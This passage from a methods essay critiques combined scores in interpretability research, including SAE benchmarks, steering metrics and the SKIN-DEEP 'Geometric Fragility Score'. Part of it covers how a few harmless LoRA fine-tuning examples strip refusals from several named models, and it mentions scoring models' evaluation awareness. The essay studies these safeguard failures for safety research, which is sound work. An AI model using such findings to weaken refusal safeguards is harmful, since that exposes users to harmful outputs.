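Fixed anchors avoid these problems if there are defensible values for the two ends. Karvonen and colleagues use them to test whether an SAE separates gender from profession. They train a classifier on biographies in which the two always coincide, then remove the gender-related SAE features and measure how well the classifier identifies professions in balanced data. The lower anchor is its accuracy before the removal, and the upper anchor is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these are 0.65 and 0.95, and removal raises accuracy to 0.80, the score is (0.80 − 0.65)/(0.95 − 0.65) = 0.5.

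Anchors can also come from the study itself. In Karne's data, an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had a J of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences and 0.63 for English paraphrases. The scaled overlap is therefore (0.39 − 0.13)/(0.63 − 0.13) = 0.52. These anchors also have sampling error, and the scaled overlap becomes unstable if the two anchors are close together.

### An index of dynamical regimes

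Z-scoring affects what a score means, as one published index shows. In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) applied two measures from brain research to GPT-2-medium as it generated 256 tokens. Integration measures how long fluctuations in the activations persist, and it is highest when this persistence matches a value typical of the waking brain. Metastability measures how much the synchrony among 128 activation coordinates varies over time.

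Ugail and Howard z-scored each component over all 75 trials (five conditions with 15 trials each) and averaged the two z-scores with equal weight. The last column below shows roughly what the index would be without the repetition trials. It subtracts the new average but leaves the standard deviations unchanged.

| Condition | Integration | Metastability | Index | Index without repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
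| Reasoning prompts | 0.986 | 0.041 | 0.411 | 0.27 |
| Reasoning, noise added to weights | 0.979 | 0.040 | 0.191 | 0.05 |
| Reasoning, attention heads removed | 0.987 | 0.039 | 0.167 | 0.02 |
| Reasoning, very random sampling | 0.942 | 0.040 | −0.194 | −0.34 |
| Repeating a word or phrase | 0.891 | 0.039 | −0.575 | – |

The five index values add up to zero, as they must when every condition has the same number of trials. A positive value means only that a condition is above the average of these five. Ugail and Howard say the index is relative, but they also take the damaged models' positive scores as a sign that these models partly keep their organization. Without the repetition trials, both scores would be close to zero, even though the damaged models would be the same.

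The z-scores also don't show how small the raw differences are. Average metastability ranges only from 0.039 to 0.041. For this reason, Ugail and Howard recommend reporting the spread and effect size of each component, but they don't report either.

They attribute the low score for repetition mainly to metastability. But the model with attention heads removed has the same metastability to three decimals, and its score is 0.74 higher. Only integration clearly differs between the two, so it probably accounts for most of the gap. Showing the components next to the score makes such errors easier to catch.

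The evidence for the ordering of the conditions is also mixed. In early layers, the model with heads removed scored 0.444 and the intact model scored 0.196. The published significance tests also do not match the standard errors. For the comparison between reasoning and repetition, the paper reports a t-statistic of 2.48, but the means and standard errors imply about 7.9.

A better approach would be to calculate each component's mean and standard deviation once, on a fixed reference set such as a public sample of web text, and reuse them in every study. A given index value would then mean the same thing even when the conditions change.

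### Equal, hand-set and fitted weights

Most combined scores give every component the same weight. The OECD handbook points out that equal weighting is still a choice of weights, and that it can weight groups of components unequally. Yang and colleagues average eleven side effects, of which one measures language quality, five measure task ability and five measure safety and reliability. Language quality therefore gets 9% of the weight and the other two groups get 45% each. Averaging within each group first would give each group a third of the weight.

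Correlated components cause a similar imbalance. Suppose a score averages three z-scored components, two of which correlate at 0.9 with each other and are uncorrelated with the third. The correlated pair supplies 79% of the score's variance. If the researcher averages the pair into one component first, its share falls to 49%.

Including both the Jaccard index and the Dice coefficient, or both d and AUROC, has nearly the same effect as doubling the weight of one measure.

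A high correlation does not always mean double counting, though. In an example from the OECD handbook, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they may still measure different aspects of how firms adopt technology. Whether to reduce their weight depends on what the score is meant to measure.

Researchers sometimes set weights by hand. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) scores responses for six internal states, such as awareness of being evaluated and perceived risk. Each score is a hand-weighted sum of simple indicators, such as word counts, section headers and hedging phrases, with each indicator capped at 1.

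Several indicators appear in more than one score. Section headers count toward evaluation awareness and self-assessed capability, and brevity counts toward computational effort and task focus. When Li and colleagues steered a 30-billion-parameter model along all six directions at once, five of the six scores moved as predicted. They took this as evidence of independent control, but if each score were equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, at least five would match the predictions 11% of the time. Shared indicators also make the scores more likely to move together.

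Li and colleagues checked the scores using prompts meant to raise evaluation awareness and perceived risk. In the two smallest models, these prompts lowered the corresponding scores. Li and colleagues conclude that small models don't distinguish these situations, but it could also be that the scores don't measure the intended states in those models.

Fitting weights requires an outcome to predict. For example, a researcher could use logistic regression to find the weights that best predict whether ablating a feature changes the output, then test the score on features left out of the fit. Without an outcome, some researchers take the weights from the first principal component of the measures. This gives the most weight to measures that vary together, so it can make double counting worse.

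The choice of weights can change a ranking substantially. The OECD handbook ranks 23 countries on an index of technological achievement using five weighting methods. Finland comes first or ties for first every time, but Norway ranges from 5th to 16th. It is worth repeating a ranking with several reasonable sets of weights and reporting each item's range of positions.

### How far can a high component offset a low one?

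The arithmetic mean lets a high value on one component make up for a low value on another. The geometric mean of k components, the kth root of their product, allows less of this. The harmonic mean, k divided by the sum of their reciprocals, allows less still, and the minimum allows none.

The table compares two cases with three components each. The last two columns use a simpler score with two components, both starting at 0.5. These columns show how high one component must rise to keep the score the same when the other falls.

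| Rule | (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.45) | Other falls to 0.4 | Other falls to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Geometric mean | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.67 | Impossible |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.45 | Impossible | Impossible |

The arithmetic mean ranks the first case higher, but all the other rules rank the second higher. If the components are different estimates of the same thing, the arithmetic mean makes sense because it averages out their errors. If a claim requires all the components to hold, a rule that penalizes low values is more suitable.

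An arithmetic mean can reward a method that meets only one of two required criteria. For example, one test in *SAEBench* measures whether an edit to SAE features can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving related facts alone. The score averages success at changing the target and success at leaving the rest unchanged. If both run from 0 to 1, an edit that does nothing gets 0.5, whereas the geometric mean would give it 0.

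The geometric and harmonic means need components that are never negative and have a meaningful zero, so they don't work with z-scores. They are also sensitive to noise near zero. The geometric mean of (0.5, 0.5, 0.01) is 0.14, but changing the last value to 0.001 lowers it to 0.06. Subtracting a chance baseline often produces values this close to zero.

### Combine first or average first?

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, has a language model rate each response from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the target concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. Without the fluency rating, a steered model could score well by producing disconnected fragments about the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, a convention that *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space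 Structure* (2026) calls a "zero gate".

Studies differ in when they apply this formula. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) combines the ratings for each response and then averages over responses. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) first averages each rating over responses and then combines the averages.

Combining each response's ratings and then averaging across responses can give a very different result from averaging each rating first. Suppose responses are rated from 0 to 2 on concept, instruction following and fluency, and the ratings are combined with a harmonic mean. Every response follows the instruction perfectly, but half are full of the concept and unreadable, while the other half are fluent and never mention it. Each response has a zero on one rating, so combining first gives 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 2 and 1, whose harmonic mean is 1.2, although no response was acceptable.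 Averaging first never gives a lower score than combining first. If the qualities have to occur together in one response, the researcher should combine first.

The harmonic mean still doesn't show which quality was low. *Steerable by Design* (2026) therefore combines only the two unwanted effects of steering, lost fluency and poorer instruction following, and reports the concept rating separately. Yang and colleagues also separate the intended effect from the side effects, which changes how steering methods compare with a baseline that puts the request in the prompt. Some recent steering methods beat this baseline on the *AxBench* score, but none of the methods that steer activations had a stronger intended effect than the baseline without also having greater average side effects.

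### Uncertainty in the combined score

A combined score needs its own confidence interval. Combining the components' standard errors as if they were independent usually understates the uncertainty, because measures computed on the same inputs tend to have positively correlated errors. If two components each have a standard error of 0.10, their average has a standard error of 0.07 when the errors are uncorrelated and 0.095 when the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

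A simpler approach is to resample the inputs, keeping clusters whole, and repeat the entire calculation each time, including any scaling that depends on the data, baselines estimated from the inputs, and choice of layer or features. The spread of the resulting scores then reflects all these steps. Neighbor overlap again needs subsets drawn without replacement.

Small differences between combined scores are often within this noise. The arithmetic means of the two cases above differ by 0.017. If the six values have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.05, the difference has a standard error of 0.041, so ranking the two cases by their means is not much better than guessing.

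The combined score also has its own chance baseline, even if each component has a baseline of zero. Suppose three components each average zero by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the researcher replaces negative values with zero. The combined score then averages about 0.04 by chance. For a score that measures a difference between conditions, the researcher can find this baseline by shuffling the condition labels and repeating the whole calculation.

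### Why p-values should stay out of the score

A component such as 1 − p depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, so a combined score that includes it would rise with more data even if the network and the effect stayed the same.

There are valid ways to combine p-values, but they answer a different question. Fisher's method multiplies k p-values together, in the form

$$X = -2\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p_i$$

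and compares X with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Stouffer's method converts each one-sided p-value to the standard normal value $z_i$ that it corresponds to, then calculates

$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i$$

and compares Z with a standard normal distribution. Both test the null hypothesis that there is no effect in any of the tests. A small combined p-value means that at least one effect is probably real, without showing which one or how large it is.

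Fisher's method is more sensitive to a single very small p-value, and Stouffer's to several moderately small ones:

| One-sided p-values | Fisher | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| 0.001, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.016 | 0.097 |

Fisher's and Stouffer's methods both assume that the p-values are independent. This is reasonable when a researcher tests the same feature on three unrelated sets of prompts, but not when three measures come from the same activations. As an extreme example, if a researcher enters one result with p = 0.10 three times, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.032 and Stouffer's gives 0.013, although there is no new evidence.

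If the measures are dependent, the researcher can instead run a permutation test on the combined statistic, shuffling the condition labels many times and recomputing and combining all the measures after each shuffle.

One-sided p-values also reflect the direction of each effect. If a researcher applies Fisher's method to two-sided p-values, two strong effects in opposite directions can produce a very small combined p-value.

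Neither method is suitable for claiming that *every* effect is real. The researcher should make that claim only if the largest p-value is below the threshold. This needs no correction for multiple tests, since every test has to pass.

### Requiring every criterion to pass

The same logic works for measures other than p-values. The researcher sets a cutoff for each measure and accepts only items that pass all of them, as Luo and colleagues do in STEERCHECK. A good result on one measure then can't make up for a poor result on another, and the measures don't need a common scale.

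Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used such a rule to find SAE features with a clear meaning. They calculated how strongly each feature pushes the model toward every token in its vocabulary, using only the weights of the SAE and the model. A feature counts as semantic if it meets three criteria:

- Its top ten tokens have similar spellings, as "http" and "https" do.
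- The model's own vectors for those ten tokens have a high average cosine similarity.
- Its effect is concentrated on a few of its top 100 tokens, which they measure by entropy.

These measures were chosen from 23 candidates because they were only moderately correlated. Each cutoff is the median value in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. On average across all layers, 24% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B.

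These percentages are weak evidence about SAE features because they depend heavily on the cutoffs. In the layer used to set the cutoffs, half of the features pass each criterion by construction. In that layer, 12.5% would pass all three if the criteria were independent, and about 28% would if they were normally distributed with correlations of 0.6, close to those Liu and Deng report for Gemma-2-9B.

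Comparing layers is more informative. In the Gemma models, the pass rate was high in early and late layers and lower in between. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from near zero to over 50%. These patterns stayed nearly the same when Liu and Deng moved the cutoffs anywhere from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

Liu and Deng also report that dropping any one criterion raised the pass rate, and they take this to confirm that the three are complementary. But removing a requirement can never lower a pass rate, and removing even a random criterion, such as a coin flip, would raise it. It would be more convincing to show that each criterion excludes features that an independent judge also considers meaningless.

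They compared the complete rule with the judgments of a language model that saw the features without their labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.83. Since half the features in the comparison had passed the rule, this corresponds to agreement on about 92% of them. A separate test paired semantic features with matched non-semantic ones. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing the semantic feature changed the model's score for the associated token more than removing the non-semantic one did. Some of this is expected, because the entropy criterion favors features that act strongly on a few tokens.

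With strict cutoffs, a feature just below the median on one criterion fails even if it is near the top on the others, while a feature just above the median on all three passes. The rule also doesn't rank the features that pass. Each extra criterion makes the rule more likely to reject a feature that deserves to pass. If such a feature has an 80% chance of meeting each of three independent criteria, it has only a 51% chance of meeting them all.

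A compromise is to use cutoffs for the requirements and rank the options that pass by a single measure. *SAEBench* does this when it tests whether SAE features can remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. Karvonen and colleagues try many settings, keep those with at least 99% accuracy on unrelated questions, and report the lowest accuracy on questions about the dangerous knowledge. The result is easy to interpret because it is an accuracy, but it is probably somewhat too favorable unless the researcher chooses the setting on one set of questions and measures the accuracy on another.

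## How should a combined score be read?

The Geometric Fragility Score (GFS), proposed in *SKIN-DEEP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), is a useful example because its formula is short and the paper reports many of the numbers behind it. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a little further training on harmless examples can remove the refusals. GFS is meant to identify models whose refusals are easy to remove, using only their activations before anyone fine-tunes them.

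### How the score works

Lee and colleagues run 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless instructions of similar length through a model and through its base version, the model before safety training. At each layer, they keep the last token's activation vector and look for a direction v along which activations vary much more in the trained model than in the base model:

$$v_\ell = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\; v^\top\left(\Sigma_\ell^{\text{trained}} - 100\,\Sigma_\ell^{\text{base}}\right)v$$

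The two Σ are the covariance matrices of the activations. The search does not use the labels "harmful" and "harmless", but Lee and colleagues did use them to choose the factor of 100.

They then calculate two numbers per layer. One is Cohen's d between harmful and harmless prompts along v. The other is the cosine c between v and a reference refusal direction, the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts, which earlier work had found to control refusal in many chat models. The score adds up all L layers:

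$$\text{GFS} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,(1-|c_\ell|)$$

A high score means that the separation between harmful and harmless prompts is strong, occurs in late layers and lies away from the reference direction. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign of fragile refusal.

### A low score has two opposite meanings

A layer adds nothing to the score if |c| = 1, meaning v is the reference refusal direction. Lee and colleagues associate this with robust refusal. A layer also adds nothing if d = 0, meaning harmful and harmless prompts do not separate along v, which could happen in a model that never learned to refuse. A low score is therefore reassuring only for a model that already refuses harmful requests.

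The two factors are also linked. Let δ be the difference between the harmful and harmless mean vectors, and s the pooled standard deviation along v. If the reference direction comes from the same prompts and layer, then |d| = ‖δ‖|c|/s, and the layer's term becomes

$$\frac{\ell}{L}\cdot\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{s}\,|c|\,(1-|c|)$$

With ‖δ‖/s fixed, the score is highest at |c| = 0.5 and falls to zero on both sides. Moving v further from the refusal direction can therefore raise or lower the score.

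In practice the score never reaches zero, because |d| can't be negative. With 500 prompts per condition and no true separation, |d| averages about 0.05, so a 32-layer model would score about 0.8 by chance.

### Deeper models get more weight

The depth weights add up to

$$\frac{1+2+\dots+L}{L} = \frac{L+1}{2}$$

The layer weights sum to (L + 1)/2, which is 14.5 for a 28-layer model such as Qwen-2.5-7B and 21.5 for a 42-layer model such as Gemma-2-9B. If both had the same d and c at every layer, Gemma would score 48% higher. Dividing the score by (L + 1)/2 gives a weighted average over layers, which removes this effect of depth.

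The published scores may already include such a correction. The formula in the main text specifies only that the weights are proportional to ℓ/L, while the pseudocode uses ℓ/L itself. Lee and colleagues report a score of 0.18 for Starling-LM-7B, a 32-layer model, with prompts in chat format. That is far below the chance value of 0.8, but it would be plausible if the weights added up to 1, which would lower the chance value to about 0.05. Anyone comparing models of different depths should recalculate the scores with one stated rule.

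### Evidence for the separation

The separation is well supported. On held-out prompts, d was 3.23 for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.97 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 2.88 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.71 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. If both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, the lowest of these values corresponds to an AUROC of 0.97. Across 14 models, d was on average only 0.07 lower on held-out prompts than on the prompts used to find the direction. A small drop is expected because the search for the direction ignores the labels.

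The separation may partly reflect differences in topic and style, because the harmful requests came from three safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from two general collections of instructions. Reporting d for the base models would show how much of the separation existed before safety training.

Another strength is the table that the procedure produces along with the score. For every layer, the table gives d, the cosine and the results of two tests on the full activation vectors, so a reader can see whether a score comes from one layer or many.

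The ablation results are weaker. Lee and colleagues removed v at one layer in each of six models and measured refusal on 100 harmful prompts. Refusal clearly fell in only one model, from 31% to 9%, whereas removing the reference direction clearly lowered it in three. The score therefore weights separation most heavily when it lies away from the direction that more often affects refusal. Lee and colleagues counted a drop as clear only if the confidence intervals did not overlap, which is a strict criterion. In another model, removing v lowered refusal from 22% to 11%, and since both rates come from the same prompts, McNemar's test might have found a significant difference.

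### Does the score predict what fine-tuning does?

To test the score against behavior, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on up to 200 harmless examples. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The table shows how often the five models that were safe at the start then complied with 50 harmful requests:

| Training examples | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-14B | Tulu-3-8B |
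|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 5 | 0% | 2% | 4% | 0% | 80% |
| 10 | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 50 to 150 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 68% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The other two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, complied with 30% and 84% of requests before fine-tuning and with all of them after five examples.

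Gemma had the lowest GFS of the seven models and was the only one that still refused anything after fine-tuning on 200 examples. The abstract therefore says that GFS identifies before fine-tuning which initially safe model will retain the most refusal, and calls the score "a practical pre-deployment diagnostic".

This is very little evidence that the score predicts the outcome. Six of the seven models tied at 100% compliance, so the score only had to pick out Gemma. A score unrelated to the outcome would rank Gemma lowest one time in seven, or one time in five among the initially safe models. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds for the four core models (Llama, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral and Gemma), and Gemma's final compliance ranged from 48% to 80%. Gemma's result is therefore repeatable, but the sample size is still seven because the unit of analysis is the model.

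The result also depends on the endpoint. Gemma complied with every request between 10 and 150 examples but later regained some refusals. Qwen-2.5-3B retained the most refusal after 10 examples, and Tulu retained the most after 25.

Simpler measures would have picked out Gemma too. Among the four core models, it had the largest peak d, the highest average cosine with the refusal direction and the highest refusal rate before fine-tuning.

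The limitations section is more careful than the abstract. It restricts the link to the models tested and calls for validation on separate ones.

No score computed from the model alone can fully predict the outcome, because the outcome also depends on the training data. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) estimates how strongly a dataset would affect the parameters that matter for safety. In full fine-tuning on seven datasets, this estimate distinguished the ones that damaged safety from those that did not.

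### Which component drives the score?

The weights assigned to the components of a combined score do not show how much each component influences it. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) measures that influence after the score is computed, in the linear case by squaring each component's correlation with the score. For example, if a dean gives equal weight to three uncorrelated measures of staff performance, and publications have seven times the variance of each of the other two, publications account for 78% of the variance in the average.

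For GFS, the published numbers for the core models allow a rough check:

| Model | Total depth weight | d along v at the peak layer | 1 − average cosine | Product | Product without depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.5 | 2.74 | 0.84 | 38 | 2.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.5 | 2.86 | 0.74 | 31 | 2.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 16.5 | 1.81 | 0.90 | 27 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.5 | 2.81 | 0.67 | 40 | 1.9 |

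Lee and colleagues attribute Gemma's low score to its high cosine with the refusal direction. But that cosine makes Gemma's last factor only 9% smaller than Qwen's, and Gemma doesn't have the lowest value for either product. Both products use d from a single layer, whereas the actual score is a sum over all layers. Gemma's low score must therefore depend on how d and the cosine vary across its other layers, which the layer table would show.

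Starling is another reason to doubt that the cosine determines the ranking. Of the eight models tested in chat format, Starling had the refusal direction furthest from the directions the search found. That distance should raise its score, but the score was very low. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that separation and depth also matter.

### Does the ranking survive other choices?

Lee and colleagues report that their findings hold under other depth weights. That check does not cover the cosine factor, the factor of 100 or the prompt format. The format matters a great deal, since the peak d for Mistral-7B-v0.3 was 2.7 with raw prompts and 6.2 with chat formatting.

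Four of the 16 ranked models were trained only with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, and they took the top four places. A random order would put these four on top one time in 1,820, but models that share a base model are not independent. Lee and colleagues sensibly treat the pattern as a hypothesis.

Country indices offer examples of broader checks. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) tries different weights, a geometric mean and leaving out one indicator at a time. These changes affect a few countries, mostly in the middle of the ranking. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) compares 16 alternatives to the arithmetic mean on ten fictitious countries. Thirteen gave rankings that correlated with the arithmetic mean's ranking at 0.88 to 0.99, but two methods that take their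 weights from the data reached only about 0.55. When rankings are sensitive to the choice of method, the paper recommends asking whether a single score is justified and publishing the components beside it.

### Is the difference larger than the noise?

Lee and colleagues give intervals for d and for the ablation results, but a reader comparing two models needs one for GFS itself. Resampling the prompts and repeating the whole calculation would provide it.

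Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, did something similar for *SAEBench*, scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. If the five scores have a standard deviation of s, two single-run scores must differ by about

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.9\,s$$

to be distinguishable at the 95% level, where 2.78 is the t-value for four degrees of freedom. For the most reliable metrics, this threshold was below 0.01. For one version of targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing a few features harms one classifier more than others, it was 0.083, although the average score was only 0.094.

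Those figures don't include variation from retraining the SAE. Chanin trained four similar variants with three seeds each, and on several metrics a different variant scored best for each seed.

Changing the scoring procedure can affect scores even more. Van der Ben and colleagues studied automatic-interpretation scores, which rate how well a language model's description of a feature predicts where the feature is active. They varied the text collection, the random sample of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices explained more of the variance in scores than the SAE's architecture did, for all four metrics and both models. For one metric in Pythia-160M, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance and architecture for less than 7%.

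The intraclass correlation is the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features. For the same metric, it was about zero across random samples, and the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance.

Chanin, however, found that *SAEBench*'s automatic-interpretation score barely changed between seeds, with a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. The results are compatible because noise in individual features largely cancels when a score averages over many of them. An SAE's average can therefore be repeatable even when the list of its best features changes. Comparing averages from different papers is still risky, since changing the text collection moved one metric's average from 0.57 to 0.71.

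### Does the score predict anything it was not built from?

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin found that, at settings that remove 500 features, two *SAEBench* metrics fell as SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Heap and colleagues found similar scores for trained and randomized networks, which points to the same problem.

A stronger test compares the score with a separate outcome. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and tested whether those with higher automatic-interpretation scores were also better for steering. Kendall's tau between the two measures was 0.30, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Tau is the share of SAE pairs that both measures rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.30 means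 that the more interpretable SAE was better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The average tau is too low to be useful for choosing an SAE, and it hides large differences. Tau was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token and −0.22 among those with about 520, although the second value was not significantly different from zero. When Wang and colleagues steered only with features that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token, tau fell to 0.08. Part of that drop may be noise, because they tried several groups of features per SAE and kept the best result.

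A useful score should also predict better than its simplest component. In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju tested whether the stability of distances between inputs predicts how well embedding models can be steered. A version that used the task's labels correlated with steerability at 0.89 to 0.97 across 35 to 69 models. The correlation was still 0.62 to 0.76 after accounting for how well the classes separate, so the score added information beyond separation. A version without labels correlated at only about 0.10 on real tasks.

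### What to report with a combined score

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that automatic-interpretation studies report the text collection, how they sampled examples and how often, the model that wrote the descriptions, and at least one measure of stability. For combined scores in general, a paper should give:

- the exact formula, including any rescaling of weights, and the score expected by chance
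- every component for every item, by layer if the score adds up layers
- the prompts, their format, the token position and the model versions
- an interval from repeating the whole calculation on resampled inputs
- each item's range of ranks under other reasonable weights and scalings, and with each component left out
- the result on a separate outcome, with the endpoint fixed in advance and the number of independent cases
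- how well the best single component and a simple baseline, such as the initial refusal rate, predict the same outcome
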